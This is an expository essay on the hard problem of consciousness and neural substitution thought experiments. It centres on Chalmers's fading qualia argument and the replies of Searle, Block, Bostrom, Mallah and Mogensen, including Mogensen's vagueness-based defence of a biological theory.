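# The hard problem of consciousness and the replacement of brain parts by artificial ones

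## The hard problem and the claim about replacing parts of a brain

The hard problem of consciousness is the problem of explaining why and how experience accompanies physical processes. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the name for a 1994 conference talk and described the problem in print in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Much of the debate since then has concerned neural substitution, an imagined operation in which surgeons replace neurons or whole brain regions with artificial parts meant to do the same work. Ordinary brains can't show whether experience depends on this work or on the living tissue that does it, because the two always occur together. The operation would separate them by replacing the tissue while preserving the work.

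A hypothetical patient has a tumour in the small area of her visual cortex that handles colour. Her surgeons cut out the tissue and replace it with a chip that receives the same signals and sends on whatever signals the tissue would have sent. After she recovers, she sorts red wool from green as quickly as before and remarks that the tomatoes on the windowsill look ripe. When the doctors ask whether colours look any different, she says that nothing has changed.

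She might be right. But tomatoes might now look to her the way the sky used to, or no longer look any colour at all, and she might still say the right words because the chip keeps the rest of her brain running as before. The case is imaginary, and whether any chip could do this job is a separate empirical question.

### The easy problems and the hard one

People use the word "consciousness" for several different things, most of which pose no special mystery. Chalmers's "easy problems" are to explain how people discriminate stimuli and react to them, how the brain integrates information, how people access and report their own mental states, how attention focuses on one thing, how people deliberately control their behaviour, and how waking differs from sleep. "Easy" is relative, since he expects the details to take a century or two of experimental work. But we know roughly what an answer would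 look like, because each problem concerns an ability, and we can explain an ability by finding the mechanism that performs it. Biologists explained genes this way when they found that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Once they had explained how it does so, there was no further question of what makes DNA a gene.

The complaint does make sense when applied to experience. Suppose neuroscientists finish the list, and can follow light from a tomato into the retina, through the cortex and out again as the words "that one's ripe". Someone can still ask, without misunderstanding any of the words, why this processing comes with a look of red, or with any look at all. Chalmers argues that the hard problem is not about the performance of functions, so explaining more functions does not solve it. By "function" he means any causal role that something plays in producing behaviour, whether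 or not it has a purpose or was designed. Part of the dispute about substitution is over this word.

Chalmers's main test case was a theory from Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who proposed in 1990 that oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. Part of its appeal was that synchronised firing might bind together the colour and shape of an object, which the brain processes separately. Chalmers argued that even if the theory is correct, it explains binding, and perhaps how bound information gets into working memory, but not why bound information should feel like anything. The oscillations could fill in the detail only if someone already knew why binding gives rise to experience.

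This can sound like vitalism, the old view that living things need a vital spirit because chemistry could never account for them. Chalmers thinks the two cases differ. Vitalists doubted that chemical processes alone could make things grow, adapt and reproduce, and biochemists settled the doubt by showing that they could. People who press the hard problem already accept that neurons can discriminate colours and produce reports. Chalmers's reply assumes that experience is part of the data any theory has to explain. His opponents mostly attack this assumption, because the reply fails if experience is itself a piece of theory that a better theory could drop.

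### Qualia, the explanatory gap and zombies

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Many definitions add more to this. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* gives a common one, that qualia are the private, subjective and qualitative aspects of an experience, and warns that the term can introduce unnoticed preconceptions about the thing under study. *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons* objects more strongly, comparing qualia to dark matter. Dark matter may not exist, but physicists introduced it to explain a family of gravitational effects that rival theories can also try to explain. A quale defined as whatever remains after every mechanism and function has been accounted for explains no such effects, so no finding could ever identify it.

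That is a fair objection to the loaded definition, but the patient's case requires only that red things looked some way to her before the operation, which few people would deny about themselves. Any claim that nobody can test what happened to her should follow from an argument rather than from the definition of the word.

In 1983, the philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" for the missing step between an account of the brain's functions and an account of experience. Chalmers illustrates the gap in a 1995 Scientific American article with a thought experiment of Frank Jackson's. Mary, a neuroscientist in the 23rd century, knows everything about the brain processes behind colour vision, including how people discriminate wavelengths and come to use colour names. But she has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and does not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers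 concludes that some facts about experience do not follow from the physical facts. Levine and others draw the milder conclusion that there is a gap in our concepts but experience may still be physical.

A philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate of a conscious human being that has no experience. It would still talk about ripe tomatoes and complain of headaches. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist, but if the description of one contains no contradiction, then the complete physical facts about a person do not logically guarantee that she has experiences. The patient with the chip is not a zombie, even if she no longer experiences colour, because she differs physically from her old self. Her brain may have the same pattern of activity as before, but it takes further argument to extend a conclusion about exact physical duplicates to her.

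### What "the same work" means

The chip is supposed to do the same work as the tissue, and that phrase needs a definition. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supplies one. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs, and to specify one it takes three things:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
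- rules of dependence, which fix how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous states.

The specification leaves open what the components and their states are physically.

A very small system shows how this goes. It has three components, A, B and C, and each has two states, firing and quiet. Time runs in steps. A fires one step after a signal arrives on its own input line, and so does B on its line. C fires if A and B both fired one step earlier, and C's firing is the output. Three components with two states each give eight possible states of the whole, but C's own previous state makes no difference to what C does next, so four rows are enough to describe C:

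| A at one step | B at the same step | C at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | quiet |
| quiet | firing | quiet |
| firing | quiet | quiet |
| firing | firing | firing |

Neurons can realise this. Suppose cells A and B each form a synapse on a third cell, C, and a step lasts ten milliseconds. A pulse of transmitter from either cell raises C's voltage about halfway to its firing threshold, and pulses from both within the same step make C fire. The effect of a single pulse must fade before the next step. Otherwise, a pulse from A followed a step later by one from B might make C fire, and the table would no longer describe the cells.

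Chips can realise the table too. A and B are then small circuits that each hold a wire at one volt or zero, and C is a circuit that goes to one volt on the next clock tick if both wires were at one volt. "Firing" now means being at one volt. The cells and the circuits have almost nothing in common physically, but the same table describes both. In a mixed version, A and B remain living cells and a circuit replaces only C, as in the patient's operation but on a smaller scale. A sensor detects the transmitter from A and B, and an effector passes C's output on to the next cells.

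The table also covers situations that never occur. Suppose A and B always fire together during a ten-minute period. If C were built just to copy A, it would still behave correctly for those ten minutes. But the table has a row in which A fires alone, and in that case this C would fire and a correct one would not. Two systems share a functional organisation only if they would do the same thing in every row, even if some of those situations never occur.

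### Fine enough grain

A single system has many functional organisations, depending on how finely one divides it. One could treat A, B and C together as a single box that fires two steps after signals arrive on both lines, and a box with quite different insides would fit that description equally well. One could also treat every ion channel in the membrane of C as a component. So "same functional organisation" means little until one fixes a level. Chalmers chooses a level fine enough to determine all of a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. Describing the brain as two hemispheres that affect each other would be far too coarse. He thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be.

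The choice of level matters because the definition's standard is behaviour. The definition does not guarantee that the level of detail that determines a person's behaviour also determines her experience, so that claim needs an argument.

Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organisation at this grain and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers adds the condition about states because, for example, a sleeping twin might have the same organisation as his waking brother but would certainly not have the same experiences. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has the same experiences as that system.

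If the patient's chip preserves her organisation at a fine enough grain, she is now a functional isomorph of the person she would have been without the tumour. In that case she was bound to say that nothing had changed, because her organisation fixes what she is disposed to say and the surgeons preserved that organisation.

### Possible in which sense

Much of the argument concerns what is possible, a word with three senses that are easily confused. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is metaphysically possible if things could really have been that way, given what the things are. In the usual example of the difference, "water is not H2O" contains no contradiction that anyone could find by thinking about the words, but many philosophers hold that nothing without hydrogen and oxygen could have been water. A situation is nomologically possible if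 the actual laws of nature allow it. A rocket that overtakes light is logically possible but not nomologically possible, because it would violate relativity.

Chalmers separates two questions about the laws that connect brains with experience. The first is about their strength, meaning whether they hold with logical or metaphysical necessity or only in the way that gravity holds, and this is the question zombies bear on. The patient's chip bears on the second question, which is about the shape of the laws, or which physical properties of a brain the experience depends on. This second question concerns nomological possibility, so we need to know whether her colours would vanish under the laws of this world if surgeons did the operation. Being able to imagine them vanishing is not evidence that they would, just as being able to imagine a world without relativity is not evidence against Einstein.

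The claim about replacing parts of a brain is not about what engineers can build. They might never be able to make a perfect artificial neuron, perhaps because the parts would not fit in the space, even though such a neuron would break no law of nature.

### Three views about where experience comes from

Functionalism is the view that functional organisation determines mental states. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes the computational form of this view, in which mental states arise from suitable computation, regardless of the physical medium. Most functionalists would expect the patient to keep seeing red.

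Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties which other materials may lack. Its best-known defender, John Searle, pointed out that water pipes or wind machines could realise a given organisation, and he thought they plainly would not be conscious. A biological naturalist can accept everything the doctors observe about the patient and still suspect that she no longer experiences colour.

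Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experience but experience causes nothing. If it is true, the patient could lose the look of red without any effect on her later brain activity, because the look of red never had any effect. *On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) uses a replaced brain region to argue against the view. If a computer circuit cannot be conscious, then swapping one in might remove some qualia without changing how the brain physically operates. Whether epiphenomenalism is true would then depend on whether circuits can be conscious, or can at least join with neurons in producing qualia.

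### The claim in three theses

The claim about substitution combines three theses:

- **(a)** After the substitution, a question about experience remains.
- **(b)** Neither the person's own observation nor observation from outside can answer it.
- **(c)** A substitute whose designers ignore qualia lacks functionality that the brain needs.

Thesis (a) can be read as being about *whether* the patient still experiences colour, or about *why* anything in her head comes with experience at all. Answering the first question does not answer the second. Papaioannou (2017) argues in *Do digital computers feel?*, a message to the Extropy mailing list, that even if someone showed that redness goes with glutamate, this would not explain why there should be any qualia. Chalmers holds (a) on the "why" reading for every physical process, in silicon or not. On the "whether" reading, he grants that logic does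 not settle the matter, but argues that the best-supported answer is that she experiences what she did before. *Sensing Qualia* leaves the "whether" question much more open. It describes a human, a Martian and an AI in a field of daisies, with identical functional roles but different physical substrates, and concludes that nobody has the authority to say that all three experience the same yellow.

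Some philosophers reject (a) on both readings. Chalmers calls their position type-A materialism in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, his reply to critics. It holds that once we know what functions a system performs, we know everything interesting about its mind. A type-A materialist would say that the patient discriminates colours, remembers them and talks about them, and that there is nothing further to explain. A large minority of philosophers take this view. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 29.7 per cent of those who answered said that there is no hard problem, while 62.4 per cent accepted that there is one.

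*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) states the outside half of (b) most bluntly. It argues that behavioural tests, studies of a system's architecture and the neural correlates of consciousness all provide third-person evidence, and that no amount of such evidence can settle whether a system has experience. It discusses language models and neurons in a dish that play the video game Pong, but the reasoning would apply equally to a chip in the visual cortex. (*Falsification and consciousness* develops a related problem for theories of consciousness, using substitutions that leave a subject's reports unchanged but may change what a theory predicts.) Chalmers is more moderate. He agrees that no intersubjective test could be conclusive, but thinks theories can still compete on simplicity, coherence and how well they fit what each of us knows from our own case.

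The other half of (b) concerns the patient herself. Anyone who thinks that qualia could change in a functional isomorph has to accept something close to it, because the patient would have the same thoughts as she would have had without the replacement, and so could not form a new judgement that her colours had shifted. Chalmers describes this consequence and treats it as a reason to deny that the qualia could change. He argues that a rational person who is paying attention notices a large change in her experience, so if she can notice nothing, then very probably no such change has happened. He therefore does not hold (b) in full, since he takes the absence of any report from her as evidence, though not proof, that her qualia have stayed the same.

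Thesis (c) has the fewest defenders. The clearest is Brent Allsop, an American technologist who founded the collaborative wiki Canonizer. In an exchange that Papaioannou quotes, Allsop uses glutamate to stand for whatever in the brain really has the quality of redness. He argues that an artificial neuron that merely behaves as if glutamate were present has none of that quality, so whoever installs it is "ignoring and swapping out the important functionality" of an experience of red. Among published papers, *The causal efficacy of consciousness* comes close to this thesis. It discusses pain in an ordinary brain and argues that qualia supply later neural systems with information essential to their processing. If that is right, an engineer who left out the qualia would have to get the information to those systems in some other way. Chalmers leaves open the possibility that experience has a function.

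No known text combines the three theses, and the combination should not be named after any one person, particularly Allsop. His *Detecting Qualia* describes how scientists might detect and compare qualia, in part by connecting brains directly, which contradicts (b). He also dismisses the hard problem, writing that consciousness "isn't a 'hard problem' it is a color problem" (Allsop 2023).

The same author seldom holds both (b) and (c), because if the chip lacks functionality that the brain needs, something in the patient's brain or behaviour should go wrong, and her doctors could find it. If nothing goes wrong, it is hard to see what functionality was missing, at least in Chalmers' sense of a causal role in producing behaviour. Allsop sometimes seems to use "functionality" in another sense, in which having the quality of redness is itself a function. At other times he doubts the premise of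 the whole story. In *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, Allsop (2022) points out that the substitution argument assumes that neurons do only what logic gates do, and that the substitution will succeed. If either assumption is false, the patient may not wake up and say that nothing has changed.

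## Gradual replacement and the fading qualia argument

The fading qualia argument assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does, which Allsop doubts. The patient's surgeons replaced one small region of her brain with such chips. Chalmers imagines surgeons who continue until no living brain tissue remains, and asks how experience could disappear along the way. He finds no believable answer and concludes that it would not disappear. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls this perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not be made of any particular material, although he thinks it fails.

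### One neuron at a time

Philosophers had used the idea before. Zenon Pylyshyn described it in 1980, in a commentary on an article in which Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. Pylyshyn asked readers to imagine chips replacing more and more of their brain cells while keeping each cell's inputs and outputs the same. On Searle's view, you would probably go on talking exactly as you do now, but at some stage you would stop meaning anything by it. Pylyshyn found that astonishing. Steven Savitt took up the subject in the same journal two years later. Cuda (1985) used homunculi, tiny people who know a great deal about neurophysiology and each carry a device that can read and change a neuron's state. He was arguing only against physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism because it would make water pipes conscious, and he said outright that he was not arguing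 that functionalism is true.

Chalmers describes the operation in more detail. First, a chip replaces a single neuron. Because the neighbouring cells are still alive, the chip needs transducers to convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals that the neighbouring cells can use. As long as the chip's outputs depend on its inputs in the way the neuron's did, the brain's functional organisation stays the same.

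Next the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips could go on exchanging chemicals, but one would be turning a digital signal into transmitter only for the other to turn it back. So the surgeons replace the equipment between them with an ordinary digital connection. In the circuit of three cells, once chips have replaced A and B as well as C, there is no transmitter to detect, and the chips can signal with a voltage on a wire.

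As the patch of silicon grows, more of the connections run inside it, and it exchanges biochemical signals only at its edge, where chips meet cells. When the surgeons replace the last neuron, that edge disappears. Transducers and effectors then connect the system only to the rest of the body, so it still takes in light and sound and moves the muscles. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to help process signals, the surgeons have to replace them too.

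### Robot, Dave and Joe

According to the principle of organisational invariance, the system at the end of this operation has the same experiences as the person at the beginning. Chalmers argues for it by reductio, assuming the opposite and looking for a consequence that nobody should accept.

Suppose, then, that Robot, a silicon isomorph of a conscious person, has no experience because silicon is the wrong material. Chalmers casts himself as the person, but Mogensen calls him Dave, which is easier to follow. Dave is at a basketball game. The players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting, the place smells of junk food, and Dave has a throbbing headache. Robot, in the same situation, processes the same inputs and makes the same remarks, but experiences none of it. Replacing Dave's neurons one at a time produces a long series of intermediate systems between him and Robot.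 Experience must disappear somewhere in that series, either at a single step or gradually over many.

If experience vanishes at a single step, replacing one neuron is enough to end a person's entire experience of a basketball game. Surgeons could swap that neuron and its chip back and forth, and the experience would switch on and off. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, but his main objection is that it would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature. In every known fundamental law, when one magnitude depends on another, it varies continuously with it. A law under which experience disappeared when exactly 50 per cent of the neurons remained, or exactly 25, would contain a jump unlike anything else in physics, and nothing would explain why the jump came at that point. The surgeons could also replace the critical neuron a little at a time, and then replacing a few molecules would be enough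 to end the experience.

The blinking adds less than it seems to. Mogensen points to evidence that ordinary consciousness may come in discrete frames with gaps between them. We would not notice the gaps, because we would not be conscious during them.

The objection about laws is harder to get around, but two philosophers, Sebastián and Martínez, tried in 2024. Some physical systems change smoothly for a long time and then collapse, and they suggested that experience might do so too. In their example, as Mogensen reports it, H measures how vivid a person's experience is, L is a number that goes down as the number of active neurons goes down, and H changes at the rate

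Ḣ = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness, H, settles at values where this rate is zero. One is H = 0, and any others satisfy L + H² − H⁴ = 0. When L is 0, vividness can settle at 1. As L falls to −1/4, that value falls to about 0.71. Below −1/4, the equation has no real solution, so vividness can settle only at zero. A tiny loss of neurons can therefore take a person from fairly vivid experience to none.

Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like this. He adds that H still passes through every intermediate value as it falls from 0.71 to zero, so the person's experience does fade, though perhaps quickly. Chalmers had made much the same point in a footnote on nonlinear dynamics.

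If qualia fade gradually along the row, then Joe, who is about halfway along it, has fainter experiences than Dave. Where Dave sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and shades that Dave can tell apart look the same to him. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a very mild twinge. Yet because he is Dave's functional isomorph, he complains about the headache and the noise just as much as Dave does. He also says that the uniforms are dazzling and, if judgements are functional states, sincerely judges that they are.

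So Joe is wrong about nearly everything he experiences, and he could not correct himself by reflecting. Robot's false claims trouble Chalmers less, because Robot is not conscious and so no subject is mistaken. But Joe is conscious, attentive and sane. In every familiar case, conscious beings with the necessary concepts can judge their own experiences reasonably well unless they are distracted or their reasoning is damaged. Chalmers treats patients who deny that they have gone blind as such an exception. Joe's experience would also fade while his abilities stayed the same, whereas in familiar cases poorer experience comes with poorer abilities. As someone falls asleep, her abilities fade along with her experience, and she does not insist that she is wide awake. Dogs probably have a poorer experience of colour than we do, and they are also worse at telling wavelengths apart.

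Chalmers concludes that the qualia do not fade, that Joe's experiences are as rich as Dave's, and that Robot was conscious all along. He offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof, so an opponent can still accept that qualia disappear suddenly or that Joe is hopelessly wrong about his own experiences, but both views are harder to accept than she may have expected. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has rich experience, and red things might still look to Robot the way blue things look to Dave.

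The argument doesn't depend on silicon, so it also applies to very different systems. Homunculi could replace the neurons one by one. Some could then take over the work of others, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus did everything using a great many marks on paper. Chalmers accepts that the resulting system would have experiences, though the homunculus himself would not share them. To people who find this incredible, he replies that it is just as hard to believe that a mass of neurons gives rise to experience, and yet it does. Those who still doubt the conclusion have to say which step of the argument they reject.

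### Why it is not a sorites argument

The series of tiny steps resembles the sorites paradox, but the fading qualia argument does not rely on the same reasoning, which would be easy to dismiss. In the paradox, a million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. The matching argument about Dave would be that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, so Robot is conscious.

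Chalmers does not use that premise. He allows that experience might fade gradually, and therefore that some small step might take a system from very faint experience to none. He objects to the cases in the middle of the row instead because Joe would be so badly wrong about his own experience. Pointing out that heaps have vague edges is therefore not enough to answer him. But a critic can still ask whether Joe's experience must be vivid, faint or absent, and Mogensen's reply starts from that question.

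### Searle's patient who cannot speak up

Searle described his own thought experiment about replacing a brain with silicon chips in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one version, the chips slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers excludes this version because his principle applies only when the replacement preserves the patient's functional organisation, and chips that paralyse her do not.

In another version her behaviour stays normal while her consciousness shrinks, and she knows it. When the doctors hold up something red and ask what she sees, she wants to cry out that she is going blind. Instead she hears her own voice, out of her control, say that she sees a red object. If this could happen, Joe would have true beliefs about his fading experience rather than being massively mistaken, but those beliefs would have no effect on what he said.

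Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's head could be the belief that he is going blind, his horror at it, or his wish to cry out. Joe's remaining neurons are doing exactly what the same neurons do in Dave's head, where they help to support the thought that this is a nice basketball game. The chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, and Searle is unlikely to say that silicon is thinking the new thoughts. A person's thoughts would depend on his physical state only by some arbitrary rule if the same organisation supported "pretty colours" in neurons but "alas" in a mixture of neurons and silicon. This argument seems right, and it leaves Searle's second scenario open only to someone who thinks that beliefs can change without any matching change in how the brain works.

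It does not rule out that Joe *loses* beliefs without gaining new ones. Mallah, in *The partial brain thought experiment*, points out that Chalmers has already accepted something similar in a dispute with Mark Bishop. In 2002 Bishop imagined surgeons replacing the parts of an already artificial brain with dummies that run through a fixed sequence of states, whatever inputs they get. Like the version of C that merely copied A, the dummies behave correctly in the situation that actually occurs but would go wrong in others. Bishop argued that if experience cannot vanish or fade through a series of small steps, it must survive this operation too. But then the unused rows of the table do not matter, and it becomes hard to say why a computer runs a given program and a rock does not.

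Chalmers replied that the dummies would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so its qualia could disappear at the same time without leaving anyone mistaken. Mallah thinks an opponent could likewise say that silicon chips may gradually destroy beliefs and preserve only behaviour. Chalmers can point out that Bishop's dummies change the functional organisation and the chips do not, but this will not convince someone who thinks that belief, like experience, takes more than organisation. The fading qualia argument is most persuasive to people who already agree that Joe believes what Dave believes.

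### Whether Joe is healthy

The rule that Joe breaks applies only to rational beings with "no functional pathology". Chalmers thinks Joe meets this condition because he is isomorphic to Dave, so his processes must work as well as Dave's. Ned Block, who defends a biological theory of consciousness, disagrees in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). According to Mogensen, Block argues that on a natural reading Joe does have a pathology, because the processes Joe uses to inspect his own experience are misfiring completely. Replying that nothing can be wrong with Joe because his organisation is intact begs the question, since it assumes that working properly depends only on organisation.

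The two philosophers judge Joe's health by different standards. Suppose someone drains a car's fuel tank and wedges the float at the top, so that the needle on the dashboard still shows a full tank. A mechanic who examined only the dial and the wiring would find no fault, because they work as they always did, but the gauge no longer shows the driver how much fuel she has. Joe is healthy by the mechanic's standard but not by the driver's.

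Block's objection shows that the argument cannot depend on the word "pathology". Chalmers could instead say that Joe has no damaged tissue in what remains of his brain, draws no bad inferences and talks sensibly, and that it would still be very odd for such a person to be wrong about every colour and sound. Similarly, Mogensen thinks the argument's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but he would not be surprised if someone found one, since something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe. Joe's case should seem less bizarre to someone who already thinks that experience depends on biology, because they should expect introspection to go wrong when surgeons change the biology and leave the machinery of introspection running.

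### Less experience instead of fainter experience

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that Dave's and Joe's experiences have exactly the same quality, but that Joe has a smaller quantity of experience. Similarly, there is more pain when two people have equally bad toothaches than when only one of them does. On this view Joe is not mistaken, because the uniforms look as bright to him as he says they do.

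Mogensen asks what happens further along the row. If reducing the quantity of experience never affects its quality, then Robot is conscious too, and Chalmers's conclusion follows. If the quality stays the same until the last step, it then disappears suddenly, and Bostrom never objected to Chalmers's case against sudden disappearance. The loss in quantity may be small, since hardly any experience remains by the last step, but what it is like for the system still goes from a vivid basketball game to nothing when one neuron changes.

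Mallah instead imagines reducing experience by removing parts of the brain without replacing them. The cut edges still receive the signals that the missing parts would have sent, so the rest of the brain runs exactly as it would have done. He thinks experience clearly cannot stay the same as the remaining part of the brain gets smaller, and he finds it implausible that experience would vanish all at once, so he concludes that it must become more and more partial.

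His example is a brain that adds 23 and 45. The whole brain gets 68 and notes that it did not need to carry a one. A partial brain that lacks the parts for adding the units works out only that 2 and 4 make 6 in the tens column, and it also notes that there was nothing to carry. It believes it has added two-digit numbers. Nothing in it could reveal the mistake, because the signals arriving at its edges are the same as those a finished sum would have produced. In the same way, a brain that had lost its visual system but kept the regions that form beliefs about its own state would believe that it could see.

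Mallah, a functionalist, concludes that a conscious system can be badly wrong about its own experience without any chance of noticing, so Joe's error is no reason to say that Joe is impossible. He also recognizes that a dualist who rejects functionalism could use the case to argue that only the living part of Joe's brain produces experience, and that Joe's experience becomes partial as that part shrinks.

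Chalmers has a fair answer to the case as Mallah describes it. The rule is about systems whose cognitive mechanisms are in good order, and a brain with half its parts missing is not one. The dualist's version avoids this answer only by treating Joe's chips as equivalent to holes, which is the point the two sides dispute. Mallah shows that the dualist's position is coherent and fairly easy to picture, but he gives no evidence for it. The position also has a drawback that Bostrom's view avoids, because a partial Joe still says that he sees things when he does not.

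### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

Mogensen tries to keep a biological theory of consciousness without accepting either that Joe is mistaken about his own experience or that replacing a single neuron could suddenly end the experience of the basketball game. Many philosophers hold that only H2O could be water. Similarly, a biological theorist might say that an experience is a certain pattern of activity in neural tissue, and that the same pattern in another material would not be an experience. On this view, Dave's experience of the game would be one large pattern of activity linking many groups of neurons across his brain.

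When surgeons replace Dave's neurons with isomorphic chips, they change the material this pattern occurs in but keep its shape. The pattern is clearly brain activity at the start and clearly not at the end, with no sharp boundary in between. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one imperceptible bit at a time, while keeping its form. Halfway through, there may be no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it is certainly not a bronze of anyone else, and Aristotle's features are as distinct as before.

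Joe's experience would be like the bronze. It is indeterminate whether he has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other. He does not see a faded pink or hear a distant rumble, because those experiences would be different patterns of brain activity and his head contains no such patterns.

Mogensen needs a theory of vagueness to make this exact. One candidate is supervaluationism, on which a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. In a version with degrees of truth, a sentence is truer when it is true under a larger share of these ways.

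To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are four acceptable cut-offs for "brain activity", requiring at least 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the active tissue to be neural. Suppose also that a system in this row has Dave's experience if and only if the pattern in its head is brain activity.

| Neural share of the tissue | Cut-offs met | Degree to which "he has Dave's experience" is true | Verdict |
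|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 1 | true |
| 70 per cent | 20, 40 and 60 | 3/4 | neither true nor false |
| 50 per cent | 20 and 40 | 1/2 | neither true nor false |
| 30 per cent | 20 | 1/4 | neither true nor false |
| 10 per cent | none | 0 | false |

Joe is at 50 per cent, so he meets two of the four cut-offs. If "brain activity" means at least 20 or at least 40 per cent, he sees the uniforms as brightly as Dave does. If it means at least 60 or at least 80 per cent, he sees nothing. He does not see pink under any of the four definitions, so meeting half the cut-offs does not mean that he sees red at half strength.

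It also explains why no single neuron switches the experience off. The operation that brings the neural share from 60 per cent to just below it ends the experience if the cut-off is 60. If the cut-off is 20 or 40, the experience continues afterwards, and if it is 80, the experience had already ended. The statement that this operation ended the experience is therefore true on only one of the four cut-offs, so it is not true outright. The same goes for every other step. With only four cut-offs, the degree of truth drops by a quarter at a time, and the unclear cases seem to begin and end at exact points. A realistic example would have many cut-offs, and it would be vague which ones were acceptable.

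Joe's claims about himself no longer break the rule about introspection, because there is no cut-off on which he is conscious and misjudges his own experience. On the cut-offs where he is conscious, he is right when he says that the uniforms look bright. On the others he is not conscious, and his words are wrong only in the way that Robot's are. Joe may well insist that he is definitely conscious when this is indeterminate, but Mogensen does not think that observation gives us any reason to rule out this mistake. The rule generalises from ordinary conscious people, and nobody has an uncontroversial example of someone who is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

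If Mogensen is right, neither Joe nor his doctors can find out whether he still sees red at 50 per cent, because there is no definite answer. Thesis (b) describes a different kind of ignorance, in which there is an answer but nobody can find it. This applies to the system at 10 per cent, which definitely has no experience but still praises the uniforms.

### If consciousness has a sharp edge

The reply requires borderline cases of consciousness. Many philosophers deny that there are any, including Chalmers and Searle, who disagree about most of the other issues here. They think there either is something it is like to be a given creature, however faint, or there is not. Mogensen answers that few people have argued for this intuition in detail. Human beings evolved from single cells by small steps, and he finds it incredible that one of those steps switched consciousness on. He thinks that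 anyone who rejects borderline cases therefore has to say that everything is conscious or that nothing is. He adds that "brain activity" is plainly a vague term, so insisting that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that it cannot be brain activity.

Epistemicists think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, there is an exact number of grains that makes a heap, and an exact neuron whose replacement stops Joe's head from containing a brain. Supervaluationists face a milder version of the same problem. In the illustration, every cut-off places the end of the experience at some step, so the sentence "there is a step at which the experience ends" is true, although no particular step can be named as the one.

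Mogensen therefore has a second line of defence, which accepts that experience disappears suddenly and tries to show that this is harmless. If he wrote "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil over and over, pressing more lightly each time until he left no mark, the writing would gradually fade. Every legible sentence would still describe Teru's socks as bright yellow, and the description would disappear only when there was no longer a sentence to read.

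An experience might be like the writing, in that what it represents, such as a bright yellow uniform, would stay the same while the activity that represents it decayed. Joe would then have little chance of noticing the decay, and this would not be strange. People who try to attend to their experience of a blue sky usually find themselves attending to the blue of the sky, and Joe's uniforms would still look bright.

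Mogensen's pencil example helps physicalist opponents of Chalmers much more than it helps dualists who believe that only neurons produce experience. If an experience is a kind of brain activity, it ends when the activity stops being of that kind, and this requires no special law, just as the end of the writing requires none. But if experience is something further, which the brain produces under a law of nature, as Chalmers thinks it may be, the law still has to fix when the experience stops, and his objection to a jump in the laws applies again.

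### If the visual neurons go first

The illustration considered only how much neural tissue was replaced, not which neurons were replaced first. Suppose the surgeons replace only the neurons that carry visual information, and all of them. It is natural to think that Joe then definitely hears the crowd and definitely has a headache, but no longer sees. He still says that he can see. He would therefore be conscious but badly wrong about his experience, and the fading qualia argument would apply again.

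Mogensen avoids this with his other assumption, neural holism. On this view, the parts of the pattern that carry sound or pain produce experience only as members of a larger pattern of brain activity that joins everything together. Joe therefore has all of Dave's experience if the whole still counts as brain activity and none of it otherwise, so he cannot keep the headache while losing the experience of the uniforms.

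This does not have the absurd result that people with damage to the visual cortex have no experiences. Their surviving brain regions belong to a different larger pattern from Joe's, one that is made entirely of brain activity and contains no visual information. Joe's larger pattern does contain visual information, which is carried by silicon.

Under holism, the patient with the tumour would meet any reasonable cut-off, because her brain is living tissue apart from one small chip. She therefore seems to keep her original experience in full, and tomatoes still look red to her, even though a chip has replaced her colour area. A biological theorist who adopts Mogensen's reply would then agree with Chalmers about her and disagree with him only about people who had lost much more of their brains. This may surprise anyone who accepted the biological theory because they thought the redness was in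 the tissue the surgeons cut out.

The main support for neural holism is holism about experience, the claim that a person's total experience at a given moment is more fundamental than its parts, which are conscious only because they belong to it. This would explain why someone who hears a crowd and has a headache also has a single experience of both together. The claim also fits the global neuronal workspace theory, on which consciousness depends on information being available across much of the brain. Chalmers accepts holism about experience, with some caveats, so it is hard for him to reject Mogensen's use of it.

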